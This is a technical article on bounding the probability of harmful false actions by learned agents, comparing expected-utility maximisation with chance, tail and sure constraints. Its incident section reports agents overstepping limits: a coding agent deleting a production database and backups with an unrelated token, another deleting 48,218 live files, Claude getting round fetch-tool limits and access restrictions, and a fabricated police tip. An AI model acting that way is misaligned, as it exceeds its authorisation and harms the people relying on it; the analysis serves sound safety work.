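# Limiting the probability of harmful false actions by learned agents: hard risk constraints and expected-utility maximisation

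## What a false action is and which probabilities can be bounded

A learned agent is a computer program that acts on its surroundings to carry out a task, and that chooses its actions based on training data instead of rules written by a programmer. Companies now let such agents delete files, change databases, send payments and fill in forms on public websites, and the agents sometimes do things they should not. Designers have two broad ways of dealing with this. They can train the agent for the best average result, counting the harm from wrong actions as a loss against the gains. Or they can set a limit on the probability of wrong actions, or on the total harm from them, and look for the best average result only among the ways of acting that stay within that limit.

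Comparing hard risk constraints with expected-utility maximisation requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error.

### Policies, costs and false actions

An agent might handle supplier invoices for a small firm. For each invoice, it looks at the document and the purchase records, then either pays the invoice or refers it to an employee. The agent's policy π is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, and π(a | o) is the probability that it takes action a after observation o. A learned policy is usually encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, so nobody can simply read it. An episode is one run of the task, from the first observation to the last action, which could be one working day for the invoice agent.

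Designers score an episode on reward and cost. Reward measures what they want more of, such as bills paid on time, and cost measures damage, such as euros lost to a wrong payment or hours spent restoring a database. A designer can subtract cost from reward and train on the difference, but a hard limit on harm requires tracking cost separately.

A false action is one that the agent takes and should not have taken. The test is whether the person responsible, knowing all the relevant facts, would have authorised the action. This is a better standard than the wording of the agent's instructions, because instructions leave gaps. However, people can make mistakes when they judge what would have been authorised, and those mistakes affect any probability of false action.

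Failing to act is a different error from taking a false action. If the invoice agent refers a valid bill to an employee who is on holiday, the supplier goes unpaid and may stop delivering. In statistical terms, a wrong payment is a false positive and a missed payment is a false negative. A ceiling on false actions does not limit omissions, so an agent that refers every invoice satisfies any ceiling but is useless. The distinction also depends on doing nothing being a tolerable default, which is roughly true for payments and deletions but not for a program steering a car at motorway speed.

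Not every false action is harmful. If the agent pays the rent on Thursday when it was told to pay on Friday, the action is false but nobody is worse off. If it pays 40,000 euros to a fraudster who copied a supplier's letterhead, the action is both false and harmful. The operator has to set a threshold for harm, usually a level of cost, and whether the same action crosses it can depend on the agent's environment.

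### Incidents in 2026

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of his small company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database lists the event under 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where changes are tested, when it found a credential that did not match. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token from an unrelated file, which Crane had created for managing web domains but which permitted far more. The volume held both the live data and the backups. Crane had to use a three-month-old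 copy, and the next morning rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went on inside the model, though Crane presents it as a confession. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The agent also quoted a rule against itself, which forbade destructive git commands (git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files) unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume through Railway's programming interface is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, though nobody would dispute that the action was false.

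Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported for Railway that the company had recovered the database in full. He also explained that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface deleted it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. If the delay had been there in April, the agent would have been wrong just as often, but the same deletion would probably have caused PocketOS only an interruption, not a weekend of reconstructing bookings from payment records.

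The evidence for the September case is thinner because it comes from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer up. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in under two minutes. According to a fuller account on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer ran eleven repair tasks, and the first ten went without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project while leaving the working files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but only point to another place on the disk. While clearing out the old copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, but the job required it to delete only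 some 7,300 of them.

The number of false actions here depends on the unit of decision. If the unit is the whole clean-up, there was one. If it is the file, there were 48,218, and 87% of the agent's deletions were false. If it is the task, one in eleven went wrong. All three counts are correct, so a percentage, or a limit such as "at most 1% false actions", means little until the designer has fixed the unit.

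Anthropic itself disclosed milder cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

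On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a police tip form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting of someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic on the model's instructions, which barred logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic still classed the submission as something Claude should not have done.

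The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the department on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the event, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The false action was nearly harmless, but because of the spam filter, not the policy. An operator who logs only the damage that occurred will wrongly credit the policy with preventing harm, so it seems better to log every false action along with the harm it caused.

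### Counting per decision, per action and per episode

There are at least three probabilities that an operator might want to limit. The false-action rate is the share of all decisions in which the agent acts and is wrong. Selective risk is the share of executed actions that are wrong, so decisions to abstain drop out of the count. The episode failure probability is the chance that an episode contains at least one harmful false action. Writing "acts" for the event that the agent executes an action and "false" for the event that the action is a false one, the definitions are:

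- false-action rate = P(acts and false)
- selective risk = P(false | acts)
- episode failure probability = P(at least one harmful false action in the episode)

Here is an invented week for the invoice agent, with each day as one episode. The agent decides once per invoice whether to pay it, and any invoice it does not pay goes to an employee.

| Day | Invoices | Paid by the agent | Paid wrongly | Wrongly and with harm |
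|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Thursday | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Friday | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Week | 50 | 40 | 4 | 3 |

The false-action rate is 4/50, or 8%. Selective risk is 4/40, or 10%. Harmful payments occurred on two days out of five, so the episode failure frequency is 40%. A manager could truthfully report any of the three. (Strictly these are frequencies, and five days make a very rough estimate of the probabilities behind them.)

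The false-action rate equals selective risk multiplied by the share of decisions in which the agent acts. If the agent acts in 40 of 50 decisions and its selective risk is 10%, the false-action rate is 10% × 40/50 = 8%. The rate can therefore never exceed selective risk, and an operator can lower it by having the agent act less often, without improving its judgement.

Suppose that half of the 40 payments were easy ones for standing monthly bills, and that the agent made only one mistake among them, when it paid the rent a day early on Thursday. The operator now changes the policy so that it refers all the easy bills to an employee. Of the 20 remaining payments, three are wrong. The false-action rate falls from 8% to 6%, but selective risk rises from 10% to 15%. The episode failure frequency stays at 40%, because the harmful payments were all among the hard cases and the agent still makes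 them. A firm that tracked only the false-action rate would conclude that the agent had improved, when it had actually stopped doing the half of its work that it did best.

If the agent refers the hard invoices instead, it makes twenty payments, one of which is a harmless mistake. The false-action rate is then 2%, selective risk is 5%, and no day fails. All three numbers improve with the same amount of lost work. Operators want this kind of abstention, but it requires a signal that separates hard cases from easy ones before the agent acts.

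The share of failed days also depends on how errors cluster in time, which the two per-decision figures, the false-action rate and selective risk, don't measure. If one of Wednesday's two bad payments had fallen on Monday, both figures would be the same, but the share of failed days would rise from 40% to 60%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a measured frequency per episode. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. There is no good reason to apply this figure to ordinary use,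 since it comes from that exercise with those safeguards off. Converting it to a false-action rate would also require knowing how many actions a run contained.

### How small probabilities grow over a long task

The link between the chance of a wrong action and the chance of a failed episode is simple if the actions are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Let p be the probability that any one action is a harmful false action. An action then avoids harm with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes wrong is what remains:

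episode failure probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action independently has a probability p = 0.001 of being harmful and false, the chance of at least one such action in a task of n actions is about 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and more than 99% for n = 5,000. For small p, the chance of no harmful false action, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np), so a task long enough to contain one on average has a chance of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of containing at least one. An agent that errs once in a million actions reaches the same 63% after a million actions.

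A limit on whole episodes is demanding. By the same formula, keeping the failure probability of a 1,000-action task at 1% requires that each action go wrong only about once in 100,000 times. An agent can therefore fail in many episodes even if its individual actions rarely go wrong. If each of the 43 runs had consisted of 100 independent actions (a number chosen only for scale), a failure frequency of 21% would correspond to an agent whose individual actions went wrong less than 0.3% of the time.

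The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption because real errors often share a cause. The agent that mistook junctions for folders deleted 48,218 files because of one misjudgement. When errors cluster like this, fewer episodes fail than the formula predicts, but those that do fail are worse. In the invoice table, 3 of 40 payments (7.5%) were harmful. For eight payments a day, the formula gives a failure probability of 46%, compared with 40% in the table. Five days are far too few for that gap to prove anything, but one would expect a gap in this direction when errors cluster, as they did on Wednesday. The episode failure probability counts an episode with one harmful deletion the same as an episode with tens of thousands, so an operator who cares about the difference has to limit the total harm per episode as well.

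## Why maximising expected utility accepts rare, costly failures

The theory behind training an agent for the best average result is expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where the weights are the probabilities that the act leads to each one:

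EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | act) × u(outcome)

An agent that maximises expected utility weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds these up for each act, and picks the act with the highest total. Reinforcement learning usually has the same aim, but it maximises expected reward minus cost over a whole episode instead of utility for a single act. To keep the arithmetic simple, utility is initially measured in dollars here, so losing $1,000 is a thousand times as bad as losing $1.

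### The break-even rule

Suppose the agent can either act or abstain. A right action gains g, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining brings nothing. If p is the probability that the action is wrong, then

EU(act) = (1 − p) × g − p × L

Acting beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

act when p < g/(g + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule for programs that sort cases into classes, which is to estimate the probability of each class and then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The agent acts whenever the chance of error is below 10% if L is nine times g, or below 1% if L is 99 times g. A larger loss lowers the break-even probability, but any finite loss leaves it above zero,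 as the theory's continuity axiom implies.

An agent might handle 1,000 requests a day, with each correctly handled request worth $20, each wrong action costing $50,000, and a 0.0003 probability of a wrong action per request. That probability is below the break-even point of 20/50,020, or about 0.0004, so the agent acts every time. The average result per request is 0.9997 × $20 − 0.0003 × $50,000, or about $5.

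That comes to roughly $5,000 a day. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one $50,000 loss is 1 − 0.9997^1,000, or about 26% a day. Over a 30-day month, the chance is above 99.9%, and the average number of such losses is nine.

The rule doesn't depend on the number of requests, so by this reasoning an agent that should act once should act a thousand times a day for as long as the numbers stay the same. The rule does cap selective risk, because if every action the agent takes has a p below 0.0004, fewer than 0.04% of its actions will be wrong on average. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive the equivalent result for language models that may answer a question or abstain. They call this idealised behaviour because it assumes that the model has the right probabilities and follows the rule exactly. Even for an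 agent that meets both assumptions, the rule doesn't cap the episode failure probability.

### A trade the operator intended

The operator in this example may have no reason to object. Some standard arguments for maximising expected utility rely on long-run statistics, and they work well here. In a year, the agent handles 365,000 requests and causes about 110 losses. The losses total about $5.5 million and the gains $7.3 million, and the chance of a net loss for the year is less than one in a thousand.

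By the same arithmetic, a year without a failure is practically impossible. The calculation also assumes that the operator is still in business at the end of the year. About one month in five loses money, and a small firm could run out of cash before its average profit gets close to the expected value. And if the $50,000 is the value of a customer's lost data, the customer bears that loss while the operator keeps the $20.

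The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry, on rivals to expected utility, divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", which holds that the value of an act is its expected utility. If the $50,000 and the 0.0003 are both right, then anyone who objects to nine losses a month is objecting to the aggregation norm. If either number is wrong, the agent's behaviour may be a mistake even by the standards of expected utility. In both cases, an observer would see an agent that works well for days and then does something very expensive.

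### How the learned objective goes wrong

A learned agent gets its estimates of L and p from training, usually without either appearing as an explicit number, and training can make these estimates wrong in several ways.

The simplest mistake is setting the loss too low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models do this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With L = 0 the break-even probability is 1, so guessing gives the higher expected score however unsure the model is. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

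Adding a penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns how large the penalty is. He et al. traced one such failure to GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. For each question, GRPO has the model generate a group of responses, then scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven responses out of eight abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer scores about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The scores depend on the penalty's size only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in training.

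When He and colleagues removed the division and rescaled the rewards to keep training stable, a small model did learn to abstain more when the prompt asked for higher accuracy. It abstained on about 19% of questions when asked for 10% accuracy and about 49% when asked for 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The model was therefore answering some questions it should have left unanswered under the break-even rule, applied with the true probabilities.

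The agent can also err because the rare loss may be missing from its training data. At p = 0.0003, a training run of 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no loss at all. An agent that estimates p from the frequency of losses in such a run gets zero, so it calculates an expected loss of zero however large L is. More data helps, but slowly. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that only a small fraction of training observations bear directly on the extreme tail of the losses, so estimates get worse where the losses are largest.

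An agent can lose what it has learned about a disaster. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes this in deep Q-networks, early neural-network agents that learn from a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids the catastrophe, safe episodes replace the catastrophic ones in the store. The policy can then return to the old mistake because nothing in the remaining data discourages it. A large negative reward doesn't prevent this, because it disappears from the store along with the episode.

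### The optimiser's curse

Estimates of p that are right on average can still mislead an agent, because it acts on the most favourable ones. Suppose the true probability of a wrong action is 0.0006 for every request, which is above break-even, so the agent should never act. Half of its estimates are 0.0003 and half are 0.0009, so their average is correct. The agent acts only on the requests with the low estimate, expecting to gain $5 on each, but it loses about $10 per request on average.

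This is the optimiser's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest illustration. Three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ a lot, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this shrinkage in a correction to their original figures.

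One would hope to catch the problem by testing the policy before using it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how easily the test can inherit the error. They found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a data-driven policy, and all but two had used a predictive model to fill in what would have happened under decisions nobody took. The authors then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a world built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method reported employment gains of around 60%, in line with the 22–75% in the published work. (That doesn't make the real gains zero. One of the groups they criticised has since produced estimates that avoid the flaw.)

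More surprisingly, training separate models on separate data, one for choosing the policy and one for evaluating it, didn't solve the problem. Flexible models need regularisation, which favours simple predictions to keep the models from fitting noise. Where data are scarce, regularisation tends to draw estimates of an effect towards zero. Two models can share that bias, and an optimiser will exploit it. For an agent whose harms are rare, the scarce data are likely to be the data on harm, so one should be suspicious of a policy when the only evidence that it is safe comes from a model.

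### When termination cuts off the loss

An agent can also have accurate probabilities and an accurate list of losses and still take more risk than its principal, the person it acts for, would want. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied this with a "survival bandit", in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs and has to stop when its budget runs out. Rewards fill the budget and losses drain it. If a loss is larger than what remains, the agent registers only what remains. With a budget of b, a reward R therefore counts as

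max(−b, R)

The authors call this limited liability, by analogy with shareholders who don't have to pay the debts of a bankrupt company.

In the main example, an assistant answers a user who will leave if accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. Satisfaction is now 10, and one exchange remains.

| Reply | Possible rewards | True average | Average with losses cut off at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
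| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

A principal who bears the whole loss wants the moderate answer, but the agent correctly maximises its own expected reward by picking the very detailed one. Its penalty is 10 whether the loss is 100 or 20, and the detailed answer fails less often.

When more rounds remain, termination also forfeits future rewards, which pushes the agent toward caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small budget makes the agent seek risk near the end of the task and makes it too cautious when much of the task remains. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest true average reward.

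They also tested the idea on language models from early 2025, in a demonstration too small for statistics. The models had $1 and could flip a silver coin, which always paid $1, or a golden coin, which was equally likely to win or lose $10. In a three-round game, three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the golden coin when told to compute for as long as they needed, and the silver coin when told to keep their reasoning short. Opening with gold is the better choice for a player who never pays debts, because it gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver. The models therefore optimised better when they reasoned for longer, but this led them to take a gamble that a principal liable for the debt would have refused.

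Training can create the same cut-off by accident. Much of the harm to PocketOS came the morning after the agent deleted its database, and a training episode that ended at the deletion would have left that later harm out of the reward.

### Correcting the loss

Defenders of expected utility argue that if an agent accepts losses it shouldn't, someone gave it the wrong utilities, and the remedy is to correct the utilities and keep the theory.

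Suppose the true cost of a wrong action in the 1,000-request example is $500,000, because the original figure left out lawsuits and departing customers. The break-even probability falls to 20/500,020, or about 0.00004. At p = 0.0003, each action has an expected value of about −$130, so the agent abstains from every request. With the old figure, it was losing about $130,000 a day on average while its own accounts showed a profit of $5,000. The reply therefore works for an understated loss, because correcting the figure stops the agent without a separate limit on risk.

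Correcting the loss doesn't help if p is wrong. If the agent estimates 0.00003 when the truth is 0.0003, it still acts under the corrected loss and still loses $130 each time. Correcting the loss also doesn't help when termination cuts it off. In the assistant example, changing the −100 to −1,000 leaves the last column of the table unchanged. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to reward some other outcome instead. In this example, the principal would have to add more than 8 points to the neutral outcome. The agent would then ask for more detail, and the principal still wouldn't get the moderate answer. If the designer can count the full loss against the agent after termination, that is a better fix, but the designer has to notice the cut-off first.

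Even when all its numbers are correct, the corrected agent has no limit on how often it fails. If it receives 1,000 safer requests a day, each with a 0.003% chance of a $500,000 loss, it again acts every time, for an average gain of $5 per request. The chance of at least one such loss is about 3% a day and 59% over 30 days.

### Using a concave utility

The other version of the defence changes how utility depends on money. A utility function is concave if each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which makes large losses count for more than their dollar amount. A common choice is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

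u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is the amount of money and α sets the strength of the aversion. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth the same as a certain $38, rather than $50.

In the original example, a much milder α of 0.00002 gives the $50,000 loss a weight of about $86,000. The break-even probability drops from 0.0004 to 0.00023, so the agent no longer acts at p = 0.0003. But at p = 0.0002 it would still act on all 1,000 requests, with an 18% chance of at least one loss each day. Under CARA, independent risks elsewhere don't affect a choice, so a gamble worth taking once is worth taking any number of times. The agent's behaviour is also sensitive to α. At 0.01, the same $50,000 loss has a weight of more than 200 digits, and the agent would refuse practically any request that carried that risk.

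Most people now interested in concave utility for AI want it for a different purpose. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose giving an AI constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over the resources it controls itself, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a modest, likely payment to a gamble on seizing power. They suggest that people could still pay such an AI to be risk-neutral with its user's wealth, in which case the request-handling agent would behave as before.

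Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether training can instil this disposition. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with α at 0.01, and trained four models to behave as though it were always in their prompt. All four followed the description well when it was in the prompt, but the two Gemma models learned it from training far better than the two Qwen models. The Gemma models' caution with their own money carried over only weakly to a user's money, which is the case that matters for the agent here. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question set close to its break-even point. Training therefore seems able to make a model more risk-averse without giving it a particular α.

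Both versions of the defence repair a learned objective that undervalues the loss. Neither changes a trade-off that the operator intended and valued correctly, unless the operator enters a loss larger than the real one. The operator can do that, but is then using a false figure to enforce a limit on probability. Suppose the operator of the original agent wants at most a 1% chance a day of a $50,000 loss. With 1,000 requests a day, p must stay below about 0.00001, and L must be about $2 million to put the break-even point there. If business grows to 10,000 requests a day, the same L allows a daily chance of almost 10%. Keeping the chance at 1% then requires an L of about $20 million, although the real loss is still $50,000.

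## Four ways to write the limit: average cost, probability, tail and certainty

An operator who enters a $2 million loss to keep the daily risk at 1% has to calculate that figure by hand, and recalculate it whenever the number of requests changes. The operator can instead state the limit directly and search for the best policy that satisfies it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways of writing such a limit. The main choice is whether to restrict the average cost, the probability of a high cost, the average cost in the worst cases or the highest possible cost.

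### The formulas

Let C be the total cost of an episode, B the total-cost budget and α the risk limit. The designer maximises expected reward over the policies that satisfy one of these conditions:

- average cost: E[C] ≤ B
- chance constraint: P(C > B) ≤ α
- tail constraint: CVaR_α(C) ≤ B
- sure constraint: P(C ≤ B) = 1

A sequential task with a limit on average cost is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A limit on average cost makes most sense when the agent can trade a little more harm now for a little less later. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give fuel as a natural example. They contrast it with the joint forces of a simulated walker, where sparing a joint later doesn't make up for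 overloading it now. Deleting a customer's database seems more like overloading a joint, because being careful later doesn't make up for the deletion.

The chance constraint limits the probability that total cost exceeds B, but not the amount by which it does. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the constraint on total cost, as this section does, while other authors apply it to entering an unsafe state. If every harmful false action has a positive cost, setting B to zero makes the constraint a cap on the episode failure probability.

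A chance constraint also needs a time limit. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that no such constraint can hold forever if the random disturbances are unbounded. They instead require the agent, starting from any safe state, to stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. The choice of T matters a great deal because an independent 1% chance of a loss each day adds up to about a 97% chance of at least one loss over a year.

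CVaR stands for conditional value-at-risk, the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes. With α = 1%, it is the average cost of the worst episode in every hundred. The usual formula is

CVaR_α(C) = minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

The best t is a cost that at most a share α of episodes exceed, and the second term adds the average overshoot in the worst episodes.

The sure constraint rules out every episode whose total cost exceeds B, however unlikely that episode is. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within B at every moment of the episode. The two constraints are equivalent if costs are never negative. If the agent can regain budget, as a car does by refuelling, the anytime constraint is stricter because it also rules out episodes that exceed B partway but finish within it. The car needs this stricter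 constraint because it can't reach the next station if it runs out of fuel on the way.

For the same B and α, a policy that satisfies the sure constraint satisfies the other three. A policy that satisfies the tail constraint also satisfies the average and chance constraints. The tail constraint implies the chance constraint because, if more than a share α of episodes had costs above B, the mean cost of the worst share α would also be above B. The average and chance constraints don't imply each other.

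### The limits applied to 1,000 requests

Each request brings the request-handling agent about $5 in expected profit, after $15 of expected loss from the 0.0003 chance of losing $50,000. Let an episode be one day, with B = $5,000 and α = 1%. Cost counts only the $50,000 losses, without subtracting the gains. If the agent fixes in advance how many requests to accept, the limits permit the following:

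| Limit | Requests accepted | Chance of a loss in a day | Mean cost of the worst 1% of days | Expected daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 26% | $119,000 | $4,990 |
| Average cost | 333 | 9.5% | $74,000 | $1,660 |
| Chance | 33 | 1% | $49,500 | $165 |
| Tail | 3 | 0.09% | $4,500 | $15 |
| Sure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average budget allows 333 requests a day ($5,000/$15), but almost one day in ten still brings a loss of $50,000, ten times the budget. The chance constraint reduces this to one day in a hundred, but the operator gives up about $4,830 of expected profit a day. The sure constraint permits no requests, because any request could cost $50,000.

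An average budget puts some limit on the chance of a large loss. Because cost can't be negative, an average of $5,000 means that cost can reach $50,000 on at most one day in ten (Markov's inequality). The 9.5% is close to that 10% limit. An average budget of $500 would permit 33 requests, as many as the chance constraint does.

The chance constraint is sensitive to its threshold. If the operator raises B from $5,000 to $50,000, a single loss no longer exceeds it, and the same 1% limit permits 495 requests. With that many requests, the chance of at least one loss is about 14% a day.

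### Turning a probability into an expected cost

Most CMDP algorithms work with expected costs, so it helps to write a probability as an expectation. Let Z be 1 if an episode contains at least one harmful false action and 0 otherwise. Then

E[Z] = 1 × P(Z = 1) + 0 × P(Z = 0) = P(Z = 1)

A cap on E[Z] therefore caps the probability that an episode fails. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this to treat average-cost limits and limits on collision probability as cases of a single problem.

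The difficulty is that Z describes a whole episode, while standard algorithms add up costs step by step. If the designer charges 1 for each harmful false action, the total is the number of such actions, N. This gives a different constraint, but a safe one, because

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

Wachi and colleagues prove this with Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, and here that sum is E[N], the expected number of harmful false actions. Capping E[N] at α therefore caps the chance of any such action at α, whether or not the errors are independent.

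When errors are rare and independent, the expected number of losses is nearly equal to the probability of at least one. With 33 requests, for example, the two are 0.0099 and 0.00985. They can differ widely when errors are clustered. Suppose one clean-up job in a million wrongly deletes 48,218 files and the others delete none wrongly. The expected number of false deletions is then 0.048 per job, so a cap of 0.01 on that number would reject an agent that fails in only one job in a million. An operator who cares about the number of files may find that acceptable.

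The standard CMDP formula discounts later costs, but bounding the probability of a false action requires undiscounted costs. With a discount of 1% per step, a false action with a cost of 1 counts as only 0.049 at step 300. An agent that took one false action at that step in every episode would therefore satisfy a cap of 0.05.

The designer can also avoid the approximation by adding to the state a flag that records whether the episode has already failed, and counting only the first failure. The undiscounted total is then exactly Z.

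### Meeting an average by mixing

Suppose a cautious policy has a cost of 0 in every episode and a reckless one has a cost of 100. An agent that plays the reckless policy in a random 1% of episodes has an average cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it meets an average budget of 1, even though the cost in those episodes is a hundred times the budget. If the reckless policy earns more reward, maximising reward within the average budget favours this mixture over always playing the cautious policy.

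The request-handling agent could likewise use its $5,000 average by accepting 333 requests every day, or by accepting all 1,000 on one day in three and none on the others. Expected profit is practically the same either way. An operator might care a lot about the difference, but the two policies are equally good under a CMDP.

Some proven guarantees also apply to mixtures. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm that meets an average limit with high probability, but the guarantee applies to an "external mixture" of policies, not necessarily to each policy in it.

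Capping the average cost of every single decision rules out trading between episodes, but an individual outcome can still be far above the average. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, consider drug doses, where a higher dose raises both the average toxicity and its variability. They cap the probability that the toxicity a patient actually experiences exceeds a threshold. To take invented numbers, suppose that a full dose has an average toxicity of 1, equal to the threshold, and that individual toxicity varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cap on the average permits the full dose, and half the patients end up over the threshold. With a 1% tolerance, Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule permits only a dose with about 40% of the full effect:

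1 / (1 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 100)) ≈ 0.40

(Exactly normal variation would allow about 46%. Their rule is stricter because it also covers other distributions with similarly thin tails.)

Randomising can also be useful for a more benign reason, which is to use the whole budget. The average budget allows 333⅓ requests, so the best policy accepts 333 and then a 334th with probability one third. Shen and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a chance-constrained problem has an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two actions in each state, with suitably weighted probabilities. The policy doesn't need to randomise where the limit has slack.

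Under a sure constraint, the agent never needs to randomise. Every action that a randomised policy might take has to keep the episode within budget, so the agent can take the most rewarding of them. McMahan and Zhu prove that, in this case, there is always an optimal deterministic policy that tracks the cost so far.

### Keeping track of the budget

With an average budget, a CMDP agent can choose its action from the current state alone and do as well as possible. A sure constraint applies to the episode in progress, so the agent's choice must also depend on its remaining budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small example. The agent can go left, which earns a reward but does one unit of damage and leaves it where it was, or go right, which ends the episode. If the budget is five units of damage, the best policy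 goes left five times and then right. A policy based only on the current state can't track how many times the agent has gone left. If it goes left with positive probability, it might do so six times and exceed the budget, so its only safe option is to go right immediately.

The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state:

budget after the action = budget before the action − cost of the action

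The designer then removes every action that could overspend the remaining budget. If the agent always has an action that costs nothing, such as referring the request to an employee, this turns the task into an ordinary one with no separate constraint. Without such an action, the agent might stay within budget now and reach a state from which every way forward overspends. Castellano and colleagues therefore compute the smallest budget k that each action a needs in each state s:

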